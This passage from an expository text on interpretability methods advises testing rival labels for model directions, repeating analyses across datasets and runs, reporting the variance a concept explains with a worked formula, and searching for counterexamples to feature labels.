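After naming a direction or an entry, the most useful thing a researcher can do is list the other names that would fit and build inputs that separate them. Kakei, Hoffman and Strick separated muscles from movements by turning the monkey's wrist, and von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience with two kinds of brackets. With a concept and three yes-or-no rivals, a full design has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups of inputs. That many would be hard to test in an animal, but a language model can process 16 groups of 500 prompts very quickly. Writing good prompts for the awkward combinations takes longer, and some may be impossible to write.

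She should also repeat the analysis on several datasets, chosen so that different things occur together in each. BERT's unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of several datasets, and only comparing them showed that the meanings differed. The case of the refusal direction is a reason to include data from the setting where people will use the model. If the method starts from random values, as a sparse autoencoder does, she also needs to run it several times, because Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries differed even on identical text.

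A probe's accuracy should come with the share of variance that the concept explains, measured on natural inputs. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs, that its presence shifts the average activations by a distance *D*, and that the variance within each group is *V*. The concept then explains

$$\frac{p(1-p)D^2}{p(1-p)D^2 + V}$$

of the total. With *D*² = 40 and *V* = 90, dogs explain 10 per cent of the variance in a set where half of the pictures contain a dog. In a natural collection where 1 per cent do, they explain 0.4 per cent. The balanced set is fine for training a probe, but it makes dogs look far more prominent in the network's ordinary activity than they are. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature showed that a low share doesn't make a concept unimportant, but the figure does tell the reader how much else is going on.

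Lastly, she can look for counterexamples to the label. These are inputs that activate the entry but don't fit the label, or that fit the label but don't activate the entry, like "short" for the entry on words beginning with S. The strongest examples are a poor place to look, because the label came from them. O'Neill and colleagues sampled texts from each tenth of an entry's activation range before they labeled it, so weak responses counted too. With images, a researcher can also use the gradient to search for a picture that activates the entry but doesn't fit the label. With text, she can test the entry on millions of passages of kinds that weren't used to choose the label. A few pages of indented code would have been enough to find a counterexample for the entry that seemed to respond to islands and beaches.
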